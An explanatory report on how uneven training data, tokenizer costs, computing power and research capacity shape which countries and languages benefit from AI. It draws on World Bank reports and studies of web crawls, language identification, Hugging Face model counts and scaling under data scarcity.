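# How unequal training data, computing power and research capacity shape which countries benefit from AI

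## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from recorded data, called training data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text; other systems learn from photographs, speech, hospital records or weather measurements. The amount of training data available differs enormously between countries and between languages. English makes up by far the largest share of text on the web, while some languages with tens of millions of speakers barely appear there. Many people who study economic development worry that this imbalance will lead countries that are already rich to get most of the benefit from AI.

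### The claim as a chain

The worry depends on several causal links, any of which could be false even if the others are true. It starts with data infrastructure, meaning the connections, devices, archives, sensors and institutions that turn activity in a country into usable data. Developers find plenty of training data where people write online, hospitals keep digital records and governments publish statistics, and little elsewhere. Models then work better for people whose language, illnesses, crops and customs are well covered in that data. Those people use AI more because it is more useful to them, so their firms earn more and their public services improve. Part of the extra income pays for more data collection and research, so the gap is wider when the next models are built.

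That final step turns the chain into a loop, which causes most of the alarm. A one-off disadvantage might fade as poorer countries digitize more of daily life, but a disadvantage that grows with each round would not fade this way.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which assesses AI in low- and middle-income countries, describes a loop of this sort among AI companies. Models tend to improve with more data, users and computing power, and established companies have all of these. Skilled researchers move to where the leading companies are, investors follow them, and the investment pays for research that attracts more researchers. This loop operates among companies and the places where they cluster, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, and does not include the farms, clinics and offices of a country that only uses AI. A loop that includes users is a separate and much less certain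 proposition. It would require better models to raise a population's income, and that income to pay for more data about the same population.

Training data needs separate attention because the problems it causes can be hard to notice and fix. Economists have long written about "inappropriate technology", inventions that suit the places that produced them but work badly elsewhere. The World Bank gives the example of a tractor built for thousand-acre fields of a single crop and shipped to a smallholder who grows cassava and millet on less than an acre. The farmer can see that the tractor is unsuitable, but someone who asks a language model about cassava may not notice a poor answer, because it can read as fluently and confidently as a good one. Since the model's abilities come from its training data, redesigning the product may not fix the problem, and someone may have to collect different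 data.

### How developers build and run a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first gather text, largely from the internet, and clean it by deleting duplicates, filtering out harmful material and adjusting the balance of topics and sources.

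The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights to slightly raise the probability of that token. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how strongly the model's parts affect one another. After trillions of these predictions, the weights encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and many prejudices, because these all help predict what people write.

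The make-up of the collection matters because pretraining lowers the average penalty for the model's guesses over the whole collection. The usual penalty for a guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If one token in a thousand comes from Hausa, a major language of West Africa, Hausa supplies about a thousandth of the terms in the average, so a model can reach an excellent average while doing badly in Hausa. In practice, models do somewhat better in Hausa than this proportion suggests. Developers can repeat scarce text more often during training, and a model can use in one language part of what it learned from text in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

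A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions well. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, closes most of that gap. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or on material from one field, such as medical images. They also pay people to compare or rate answers and train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, so the raters' tastes also shape the product. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as needing a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of human labour.

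Fine-tuning works well for changing how a model behaves on a task, but less well for teaching it knowledge that was missing from its training data. To add that knowledge, developers can resume pretraining on a large new collection of data. The World Bank cites Latam-GPT, which a group led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence built this way from a model by the American company Meta. Training a new model from scratch is the most expensive option.

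Running the finished model does not change its weights. The model takes in the user's question as tokens and produces the answer one token at a time, and each token requires more computation. This usually happens in a data centre, which may be on another continent, and the user's phone exchanges text with it over the internet. So a country can use a model without owning a data centre or employing any AI researchers, as long as its people have electricity, a device, an internet connection and the money to pay for them. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and adapt.

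Data, computing power and researchers contribute different things to AI development. Data limit what a model can learn. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* considers their quantity, their quality (accuracy, completeness and timeliness) and their diversity, meaning how well they represent different societies and languages. A country can lack one of these and not the others. A large archive of badly scanned colonial records, for example, would provide only quantity. Computing power, or compute, determines how much data developers can use to train a model and how large that model can be. Compute is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

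Researchers decide which text to keep, which languages to give extra weight and which tests to run. If nobody on a team reads Hausa, and no benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) covers it, the team may release a model without learning that it fails in Hausa. A country's research capacity is the researchers, funding and computing time it has for building, adapting and testing AI. This capacity matters even when foreign companies build the models, because somebody has to find the faults. Buying more chips does not by itself make up for missing data, since chips cannot recover conversations that nobody recorded.

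### Producing AI and using AI

"Benefiting from AI" can mean gaining from producing it or from using it, and people often conflate the two. Countries that produce AI collect the profits, the skilled jobs and the tax revenue from both. People there also decide how the systems behave, including which languages get attention and what counts as a safe or polite answer. Countries that use AI gain when an accountant finishes work sooner, a clinic without a specialist can get a scan read, or a pupil can get help with mathematics after school.

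A country can gain from using AI even if it gains nothing from producing it. The World Bank points out that the countries that benefited most from steam power, electricity and computers were not always the ones that invented them. Similarly, for now, a firm in Nairobi can cheaply rent AI that it could never have afforded to build, because AI companies have already paid the huge cost of building their models and spend very little to serve one more customer. The bank therefore advises most developing countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and leave building the most advanced models to the few who can pay for it.

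Countries have good reasons not to settle for only using AI. The World Bank warned in its 2025 report that countries which neither innovate nor adapt AI risk becoming passive consumers, without the well-paid jobs or a voice in setting international standards. Users also depend on companies that can stop releasing open-weight models and governments that can restrict exports. Producers make design choices that affect users directly, such as which languages to improve support for next.

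Much work involves both using AI and producing AI products. A software developer in São Paulo who builds a crop-disease app on a foreign model uses AI, but she also sells a product and may hire staff. Her profits and any jobs she creates are small-scale gains from production, and they require far fewer resources than a frontier laboratory does.

### Low-resource languages and income groups

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. Hausa counts as low-resource even though about 94 million people in Nigeria speak it, by the World Bank's figure. Finnish is the main language of a country with fewer than six million people, but it counts as high-resource because Finnish ministries, newspapers and universities have published online in it for decades. Their Nigerian counterparts mostly write in English.

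Finland also shows that data is not the only factor. Abundant text in the national language may help Finns use AI well, but it has not given Finland an AI industry on the scale of those in the United States and China. Nearly all the companies that build the most advanced models are American or Chinese.

Many languages are also spoken in more than one country, so data in a language is different from data about a country that uses it. A Nigerian lawyer who works in English uses the best-recorded language in the world, but a model may still have been trained on few Nigerian court judgments.

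Most of the research compares countries using the World Bank's income groups, which sort them by national income per person into high-income (the United States, for example), upper-middle-income (China), lower-middle-income (India) and low-income (Rwanda). "Developing countries" usually means all countries outside the high-income group. China and India are so large, and so active in AI, that averages for middle-income countries can be quite different with and without them.

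### Explanations that do not depend on training data

A shopkeeper in northern Nigeria may not use chatbots because the one she tried handled Hausa badly. But she may also lack reliable electricity, an affordable internet connection or enough schooling to read the answers, or her work may give her little use for a chatbot. Income, electricity, internet access, schooling and the mix of jobs are the main alternatives to the training data explanation, and each step in the causal argument has to be tested against them.

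Some of these rival factors have causes that better data would not change. In many developing countries, governments require state-owned utilities to sell power to rural households below the market price, and repay the difference late or only after a dispute. Each extra unit sold then adds to the utility's losses, so utilities ration supply, according to the World Bank. Most people without mobile internet already live within reach of a signal, and cost is one reason they stay offline. Schooling affects more than reading, since a nurse has to know enough to notice when a diagnostic tool is wrong.

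A country's mix of jobs affects how much it benefits from AI, because language models help most with writing, analysis and programming, and less with physical work such as planting or carrying. The World Bank finds that a smaller share of jobs in developing countries is suited to AI, but that this only partly explains why they lag in adopting it. Low wages also slow adoption, since hiring a person may be cheaper than paying for the software.

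Income is the most difficult rival explanation because it affects both how much training data a country has and how much it uses AI. Wealth pays for the power lines and schools that support AI use, and for the libraries, newspapers and hospital computers that supply training data. Rich countries would therefore have more data and use more AI even if neither had any effect on the other. Steam engines and electricity, which did not learn from data, also reached poorer countries decades after richer ones. Some gap in AI use would therefore be likely even if Hausa had as much digital text as English, and the claim about training data has to explain a difference beyond that gap.

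The World Bank's 2025 report provides a convenient way to group these factors into four foundations: connectivity (internet, power and devices), compute, context (locally relevant data and content) and competency (skills). Training data fall under context, so the claim is that context accounts for much of the difference in how countries benefit from AI. Income and the mix of jobs don't have their own categories and need separate attention.

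In the summary of its 2026 report, the World Bank says that electricity, internet access and education "arguably matter even more" than shared data and computing facilities. This is a judgement about what governments should fund, and it does not measure how much of the present gap each factor causes.

Better evidence would come from comparisons that separate the effect of language data from other possible causes. Nigerians and Britons who do similar office work in English can use AI trained on the same English text, so a large difference in how much they use it would need some other explanation, though missing data about Nigeria itself could still be part of it. Comparing speakers of two languages in the same country, with similar incomes and schooling, would test whether language data makes a difference. The clearest test would be to measure how use changes after the release of a model that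 is much better in one language, because wages, power supplies and schools change very little in a few months.

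## Where training data come from and whose lives they record

Nearly all training data begin as records that people made for some other purpose, such as news reports, court judgments, product reviews and discussions about football. The World Bank describes a production chain in which developers find these records, collect them by crawling the web or paying for them, clean and label them, and then adapt them for a particular model, sometimes with a data broker as an intermediary. Records from a particular country or in a particular language can be lost at any stage, and later stages rarely recover them.

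### Making records and putting them online

A trader in Kano who takes orders by phone in Hausa and keeps her accounts in her head adds nothing to the written record. A similar trader in Rotterdam leaves invoices, emails, a web page and customer reviews. Internet access explains part of the difference. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, and in 2024 a 5-gigabyte fixed broadband plan cost 29 percent of monthly income there, compared with less than 3 percent in high-income countries. The World Bank puts data traffic per person in 2023 at 1,400 gigabytes in high-income countries, 400 in upper-middle-income countries, 100 in lower-middle-income countries and 5 or 6 in low-income countries. Much of that traffic comes from watching and reading, so a roughly 250-fold gap in traffic doesn't mean an equal gap in records. But people who have to ration their internet use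 are unlikely to write much online.

Crawlers often can't collect what people do write. They can't read private messages, and social media companies, most of them American, control access to the posts on their platforms. Writers also choose a language to suit their readers. Researchers all over the world publish in English, so a Brazilian study of dengue in Brazil usually adds to the text available in English.

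The World Bank has gathered several measures of how much of the digital record is in English. These measures come from different years and count different things. Common Crawl is a non-profit's public archive of web pages, and many developers take much of their training text from it. Hugging Face is the leading website for sharing AI models and datasets.

| What the figure counts | Date | English | Some other large shares |
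|---|---|---|---|
| People who speak the language | 2025 | 19% | Mandarin 15%, Hindi 7.6%, Spanish 6.9% |
| Web addresses in Common Crawl | July 2025 | 45% | Russian 6%, German 6%, Chinese 5% |
| Open datasets on Hugging Face | April 2024 | 56% | Chinese 5.1%, French 3.4% |
| YouTube videos | 2022 | 21% | Hindi 7.6%, Spanish 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | 2015 estimate | 98% | |

The 45 percent figure describes one archive, and software assigned the languages, but it is fairly reliable. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) gives the same share for earlier releases.

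Language is a poor guide to country, though. Over 45 percent of the documents sampled for that paper come from .com addresses, which anyone anywhere can register, so it is hard to tell how much of the archive comes from Nigeria or Peru. National web endings, such as .fr for France, give a partial answer. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) notes that for many African languages, no significant share of the text comes from sites with such endings, except for endings like .is, which belongs to Iceland but appears because the religious site bible.is uses it. Local writers may use .com or .org addresses, so this only suggests that much of the text comes from abroad.

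Collections of photographs have a similar bias, because developers usually gather pictures together with their captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) identified the countries referred to in captions containing everyday words such as "house", "road" and "flag". English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries. Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions. A model trained on photographs with English captions will therefore learn what a house looks like from many North American examples. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also reports a concentration on a few countries, including India and China, but such counts may reflect how a collection was assembled. That is probably why Iceland was the most frequent country in one large collection.

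### Sorting pages by language

A crawler copies web pages without identifying their language. Software called a language identifier then labels each page, and developers use the labels to decide which pages to keep. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) documented this stage unusually well in *FineWeb2*. They took 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, from summer 2013 to April 2024, set aside the roughly 40 percent of documents that were clearly English, and tried to build a training dataset for every other language they could find.

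A language identifier can only assign the labels it has. Three widely used identifiers have 107, 176 and 193 labels, while people speak more than 7,000 languages. Penedo and colleagues chose one called GlotLID, which has 1,880. If a language has no label, the software either removes pages written in it or files them under another language.

Language identifiers can also perform poorly on the languages they cover. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty people, mostly language-technology researchers, to label real web text in languages they knew. They used the resulting 373,230 lines in 109 languages to test eight identifiers, with a score out of 100 that combines how many of the labels are right with how much of each language's text the software finds. GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences, but only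 68.6 on the web text. (Both scores are averages over the languages GlotLID covers, and the two tests cover slightly different sets of languages.) For many rare languages, identifiers have been trained almost entirely on religious text, which prepares them poorly for advertisements or comment threads.

The true figure is probably worse than 68.6. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing identifiers to find pages for their volunteers to label, so a language that the software always misses could not enter the test. Some volunteers had hardly anything to label in their own language. Large language models were not an easy solution, at least in 2025. On African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67, compared with 91 for GlotLID, and used far more computing power.

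Even a very accurate language identifier can fill a rare language's dataset with pages in other languages. Suppose an archive holds 100 million pages and 1,000 are in the rare language. An identifier that finds 95 percent of those, and mislabels one in 10,000 of the other pages as the rare language, will collect 950 correct pages and about 10,000 false ones. More than 90 percent of the collection is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found contamination on this scale in some languages with a close, much larger relative, and contamination above 10 percent in roughly a third of the 1,900 languages they processed. To clean the contaminated datasets, they listed words common in each language and rare elsewhere, and dropped most documents that contained none of them.

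Language identifiers also give each page a confidence score, and developers discard pages that score below a cut-off. Penedo and colleagues chose a cut-off for Swahili by training small models on data filtered at different levels and comparing the results. The best cut-off, about 30 percent, removed almost 65 percent of the pages labelled as Swahili. The models did better without those pages, perhaps because many weren't really Swahili. A stricter rule, however, would have damaged the dataset. An earlier dataset included only pages with at least 70 percent confidence, whatever the language, and on these scores that rule would have removed even more of the Swahili.

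### Quality filters and what survives them

The next filters are meant to remove junk such as menus, spam and gibberish, using simple rules about word length, repetition or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Engineers tuned many of these rules on English, which work poorly for other languages because Chinese words, for example, have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more. One rule drops any page that has fewer than two of a language's most common words. When Penedo and colleagues drew up the word lists, they found so much English in some languages' Wikipedias that English words were among the most common.

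They responded by setting each threshold from statistics about the language. Filtering then improved the models in all nine languages they used for development, and the finished data beat earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, a dataset that specialists had built by hand did better still. Setting thresholds this way can therefore avoid part of the damage from careless filtering, but avoiding the rest seems to require people who know the language.

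The finished dataset covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script. Of these, 1,226 have more than 100 documents, 474 have more than 1,000, and only 203 have at least 10,000. For comparison, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an English collection of 15 trillion tokens from the same number of snapshots. In 70 percent of the combinations, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, partly because little else exists online in many of these languages and partly because language identifiers trained on the Bible are best at recognizing it. A corpus made of scripture contains hardly anything about how its readers farm, trade, fall ill or deal with local government.

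Older collections could be much less accurate. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) cites two audits of data in Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy. One found that only 12 percent of the sentence pairs in an English and Lombard dataset were usable, correct translations. The other, a wider check of three collections, found that 12.8 percent of the Lombard material was correct. Lombardy is one of the richest regions in Europe, so inaccurate data doesn't affect only poor places.

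### Buying and labelling data

Some data, such as hospital scans, never appear on the open web, so developers have to buy them or pay someone to produce them. Companies such as Appen and Scale AI collect and label data to order. By 2023, venture capital funds had invested 32 billion dollars in training-data companies. Of that, 56 percent went to the United States, 17 percent to China, 15 percent to the European Union, 3 percent to India, 2 percent to the United Kingdom and about 6 percent to all other countries. The American share is more than double the country's share of world output, according to the World Bank.

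These figures are rough. The World Bank's analysts picked out companies whose descriptions mentioned data management, data collection or data tracking, so the total probably includes firms that have little to do with AI. The figures also show where the companies are located, which may not be where they gather data. An American firm could, for example, pay people in Senegal to record Wolof speech.

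Labelling, the work of marking objects in images or transcribing recordings, employs growing numbers of people in poorer countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines because wages there are low. But the client chooses the material, so a worker in Nairobi may spend the day outlining pedestrians in Californian street scenes, which adds no data about Kenya.

### Which languages have text and models

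The amount of digital text in a language doesn't always match its number of speakers. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) scored 7,613 living languages on "vitality", based on the number of native speakers and how securely parents pass the language on, and "digitality", based on its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and a catalogue of language archives. They then split the languages at the middle of each scale. About a third were above the middle on both, 36 percent were below on both, and 6 percent had more online presence than their vitality would suggest. The other 27 percent, about 2,000 languages, had high vitality but little online presence, and Khanna and Li call them "Invisible Giants". Their opening example is Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but a much smaller online presence than Icelandic, which has about 320,000.

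Khanna and Li describe the Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, which can't be true of most of them. Only around 400 languages have at least a million native speakers, and a language can be above the middle of the scale with far fewer. They attribute the pattern to colonial rule, since much of Africa is under-represented while even small European languages are well represented. Their map fits that account, but it would look much the same if present-day income were the cause. They also propose a loop in which poor models discourage people from using their language online, leaving less text to train the next models. They could not test this because their data come from a single point in time.

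*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) examines which languages developers put their effort into. It counts the models and datasets on Hugging Face for each of 6,003 languages that have at least one documented word and a known location. It also tracks these counts over time, using archived copies of the site from each December from 2020 to 2025.

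When languages are ranked from most models to fewest, the counts fall roughly as a power law, *x(k)* = *C*/*k*^α, where *x(k)* is the number of models for the language in place *k*, *C* is a constant, and a larger α means a steeper fall. One curve didn't fit the whole list, so the study used two. Down to about rank 116, where Maithili sits, α is 0.89, and going from 20th to 40th place cuts the number of models by a little under half. After that, α is 1.69, and going from 200th to 400th place cuts the number by more than two-thirds. English has about ten times as many models as the curve predicts for its rank.

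The Gini coefficient for the number of models per language was 0.910. The coefficient is 0 when every language has the same number of models and approaches 1 when a single language has them all. But a multilingual model can be listed as covering a hundred languages, which makes coverage look more even than it is. The coefficient rose to 0.966 when only single-language resources were counted.

Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, on logarithmic scales). A language with ten times as many speakers tends to have about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin and Wu Chinese each have at least 80 million speakers but only ten models. Finnish and several related northern European languages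 with very few speakers have far more models than their speaker numbers would predict. So do Latin and Ancient Greek, which have no native speakers but have centuries of copyright-free text.

Occhini and colleagues attribute much of this to state support. Nearly all the languages above rank 116 are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, publishers and civil servants who produce text in them, and the European Union pays to preserve minority languages. The explanation is plausible, but their statistical analysis supports it less than one might expect. They included institutional status among the possible predictors of how many models a language has, but the four significant predictors were a Bible translation, the number of speakers, and the amounts of translated text and of recorded speech in two large collections. Official status may work mainly by producing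 text, in which case it would add little once the analysis accounts for the amount of text.

A second version of the analysis helps show whether income, rather than data, explains the pattern. It combined the indicators into two scores, one for digital language resources and one for general development, including income, schooling and internet use. Both scores predicted the number of models, with effects of similar size. This suggests that the link between scarce data and fewer models isn't only a result of poverty, though a correlation can't show that more text would lead to more models.

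Rich countries have these gaps too. At least one model exists for 14.7 percent of the languages of Nigeria, 14 percent of those of the United States and 6.8 percent of those of Australia. These percentages count every language equally, regardless of how many people speak it. Most of the uncovered American and Australian languages are Indigenous languages with few speakers, nearly all of whom also speak English. A Nigerian who speaks only Igbo or Hausa can't use English instead. The low percentages are a serious concern for the survival of languages, but they don't show that AI serves Americans and Nigerians equally badly.

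All these results measure the effort that goes into building models. The paper acknowledges that its count can't distinguish an excellent model on Hugging Face from a broken one or a near-copy of another. A check against published benchmarks found that they were concentrated in the same languages. Even so, an Igbo speaker may get more from one good multilingual chatbot than from a dozen abandoned Igbo models.

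### Are the gaps widening exponentially?

Occhini and colleagues also write that the divides are "widening exponentially rather than narrowing". A gap grows exponentially only if it multiplies by about the same factor every year, and the paper doesn't establish this.

The two Gini coefficients can't show change over time, because they describe the same data with and without multilingual resources. The formal test for a "rich-get-richer" process is whether the line relating rank to number of models slopes downward. But the languages were sorted from most models to fewest, so the line was almost certain to slope downward with or without such a process.

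One yearly series measures how far the counts stray from Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second-ranked language has half as many models as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. For models, this deviation grew from 0.42 in 2020 to 1.13 in 2023, then fell to 0.67 in 2024. For datasets, it fell from 0.80 in 2023 to 0.13 in 2024. A distribution that follows Zipf's law is itself very unequal, so these falls don't mean that the gap narrowed. But because the deviation for models rose and then fell, it isn't evidence of exponential growth.

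English's absolute lead is growing, but its relative lead may not be. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four on average. If English went from 100,000 models to 150,000 while a small language went from 10 to 20, the absolute gap would widen by almost 50,000 even though the small language had grown faster. The paper gives no yearly ratios, so we can't tell whether the relative gap is widening. It does point out that English already has more models than its speakers can use, so the next 50,000 will do little for them. The paper's evidence supports the weaker claim that the distribution of models has remained very unequal through five years of enormous growth.

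### Why speech and video are spread more evenly

English is much less dominant in video than in text. Hindi speakers make up 7.6 percent of the world's population, and Hindi accounts for the same share of YouTube videos. But Hindi is not on the World Bank's list of the seven largest languages on the web.

Many people learn to read and write in English, French or a national language and use their mother tongue only in conversation. Some languages have no agreed spelling, and others are awkward to type. None of this stops someone from making a video in her own language about how to repair a pump, and neighbours who can't read can still follow it. Cheaper smartphones and faster mobile internet have made such videos easy to share, which is why the World Bank sees them as an opportunity for countries where few people write in English.

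Video offers less of an opening for the poorest countries. An hour of ordinary-quality video uses roughly a gigabyte, so 5 or 6 gigabytes per person is enough for about six hours a year. American and Chinese companies also control the platforms that host the videos, and developers who want text from them need software that can transcribe the language. So far, the wider spread of video doesn't seem to have spread models much more widely. Occhini and colleagues included speech systems in their counts so as not to overlook languages that people mainly speak, but the counts were still very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.910.

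## How scarce text makes a model weaker and costlier in a language

A language with little usable text is at a disadvantage at every stage of building a model. The model's vocabulary contains few of the language's words, so the same content takes more tokens and costs more. Pretraining includes few examples of the language unless developers repeat them, which helps only up to a point. Text in other languages makes up for part of the shortage. The size of that part matters a great deal, because hardly any low-resource language will ever have as much text as English.

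### Tokens and prices

Before pretraining starts, developers build a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that barely appears in it stay split into several tokens. Each character of the Ethiopic script, used for Amharic, takes up three bytes, so one character can need up to three tokens.

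Suppose a text in some language needs *k* times as many tokens as the same text in English. Companies charge by the token, so the text costs *k* times as much to process. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a fixed number of tokens, so it holds only 1/*k* as much content. With *k* = 2, a window of 128,000 tokens holds what would take 64,000 tokens in English. Answers also take about *k* times as long to appear, because the model produces one token at a time.

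*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured *k* for the tokenizers of widely used models, using 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations.

| Language | Google (Gemma 3) | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Mistral | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Meta (Llama 3) | DeepSeek (V3, V4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Chinese | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
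| Arabic | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 4.56 | 2.63 | 2.90 |
| Wolof | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 14.32 | 6.27 | 8.50 | 6.46 |

Even French, with its huge supply of text, takes 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English. Across 124 translations, the median *k* was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The count can vary widely between developers. The same Khmer text takes 2.4 times as many tokens as English with Google's vocabulary and 14 times as many with Mistral's. Wolof has far less text online than Hindi but takes fewer tokens on four of the six tokenizers, probably because it uses the Latin alphabet and shares word pieces with French and English.

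African languages differ widely in how many tokens they need. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared translations of 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the same OpenAI tokenizer, Swahili needed 1.4 times as many tokens as English, Igbo 1.8, Hausa 2.2, Yoruba 3.1 and Amharic 6.8. A 128,000-token context window therefore holds about as much Amharic text as 19,000 tokens would hold in English. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but its accents and dots tend to make tokenizers split words into small pieces. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Serval, 2026) found that Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages it tested on OpenAI's tokenizer. Câmara runs a company that develops language models and Serval is building a French tokenizer, so both have some interest in high figures. But most of these tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts made with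 them.

Because *k* compares a language with English inside one model, it is a poor guide to which model is cheapest. Anthropic's current tokenizer has a middling *k* of 1.45 for French, but it splits every text into many tokens. The English news sentences took 84,000 tokens on it, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on the other tokenizers. A tokenizer can also get a low *k* because English takes many tokens on it. Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a Portuguese vocabulary, has lower ratios than six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages of poorer regions, including Guarani and Quechua. He concludes that Tucano is cheaper for them. But English takes over 50 percent more tokens than Portuguese on Tucano, so the low ratio for Guarani may reflect a high token count for English rather than a low one for Guarani.

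Tokens per word, a common alternative measure, can also mislead. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) used it to compare 11 tokenizers. On OpenAI's tokenizer, the ratio to English was 1.35 for Hausa and 2.26 for Zulu. Câmara's ratios for equal content rank the two languages in the opposite order, at 2.15 for Hausa and 1.62 for Zulu, because Zulu puts into one word what Hausa spreads over several. Somide's figures are still useful for comparing tokenizers in the same language, where the number of words doesn't change. For Amharic, the ratio is 7.36 on OpenAI's tokenizer and 2.47 on that of Google's Gemma 4, which is two-thirds lower. The same cut would reduce Câmara's *k* for Amharic from 6.8 to about 2.3. Meta made a similar cut between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. But N'Ko, a West African script, still has a ratio of nearly 9 on almost every tokenizer.

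An experiment by Serval shows that the make-up of the sample causes much of the difference. Serval built tokenizers with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, varying only the share of French. *k* for French fell from about 1.8 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with a quarter French. Larger shares barely helped French and made English text take more tokens. Developers can also repair a finished model. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added single tokens for characters that the original vocabulary split into several. They tried this on 12 low-resource languages, and a small Llama model often processed the shortened text in nearly the same way as the original.

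A user's bill depends on the model's pricing as well as on *k*. Google charges twice as much per token for very long inputs to one of its models, and a conversation in a language with a high *k* reaches that length sooner. In part of a long session that Serval simulated, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as its English equivalent, although *k* was only 1.41. Prices also vary so much between models that switching models can affect the bill more than *k* does. Somide estimates that an Amharic chat service with a million exchanges a month would pay about $1.3 million a year at GPT-5 prices and about $50,000 with Gemma 4, an open-weight model. Gemma's better tokenizer cuts the cost by a factor of three, and its cheaper tokens account for the rest of the saving.

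Languages that need more tokens per word do not always get worse answers. Somide found no correlation (*r* = 0.04) between tokens per word and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests in 15 African languages. Amharic needed by far the most tokens and had a middling score of 59 percent, while Wolof needed few and had the worst score, 37 percent. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Token Tax* that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. Only 12 of these results stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training data. Wolof's low score despite its few tokens per word suggests that scarce text reduces accuracy more than high token counts do.

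### Repeating scarce text

Developers have to decide how much of pretraining each language gets. A common rule gives language *i* the share

*pᵢ* = *nᵢ*^*a* / Σ*ⱼ* *nⱼ*^*a*

where *nᵢ* is the amount of text in that language, the sum covers all the languages, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. At *a* = 1, each language gets the same share of training as it has of the text. At *a* = 0, all languages get equal shares.

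Suppose that one language has 1,000 billion tokens of text, another has 1 billion, and the whole training run is 500 billion tokens long.

| *a* | Small language's share of training | Tokens of it in the run | Passes through its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 billion | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 4 billion | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 15 billion | 15 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 56 billion | 56 |

At *a* = 0.3, the small language gets more than a hundred times its natural share, but only because the model trains on the same text about 56 times.

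Repetition stops helping because the model memorizes the text. In the first few passes, it lowers the penalty for its guesses, −log *p*, by learning vocabulary, grammar and common facts, which also help it predict new text. After many passes, it gives the exact sentences it trained on a probability close to 1, so the penalty is almost zero and little is left to learn from them. Further training leads to overfitting, in which the model fits quirks of those pages, such as one author's misspellings, and gets worse at predicting new text.

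Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, used more than 2,000 training runs to look for the point at which this happens. In their main experiment, they mixed unlimited English text with German text that they artificially limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. The best result they could get in German improved as they allowed more distinct German text. This is unusually clean evidence that scarcity itself weakens a model, because only the quantity of German text changed. A comparison between Hausa and English would also reflect differences in grammar, vocabulary and the wealth of their speakers.

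They describe the falling value of repeated text with a formula. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model goes through them *r* times, the passes are worth as much as

*U* × [1 + *c*(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*c*))]

tokens of fresh text, where *c* is a constant estimated from the experiments. For small *r*, each pass counts almost in full. For large *r*, the value levels off at *U*(1 + *c*). Taking *c* = 15 as an illustration, 15 passes are worth about 10 times the original text, and 56 passes about 15.6 times. The last 41 passes add as much as five or six new collections of the same size, and they take up 41 billion tokens of training that could have gone to something else. The formula doesn't include the harm from overfitting.

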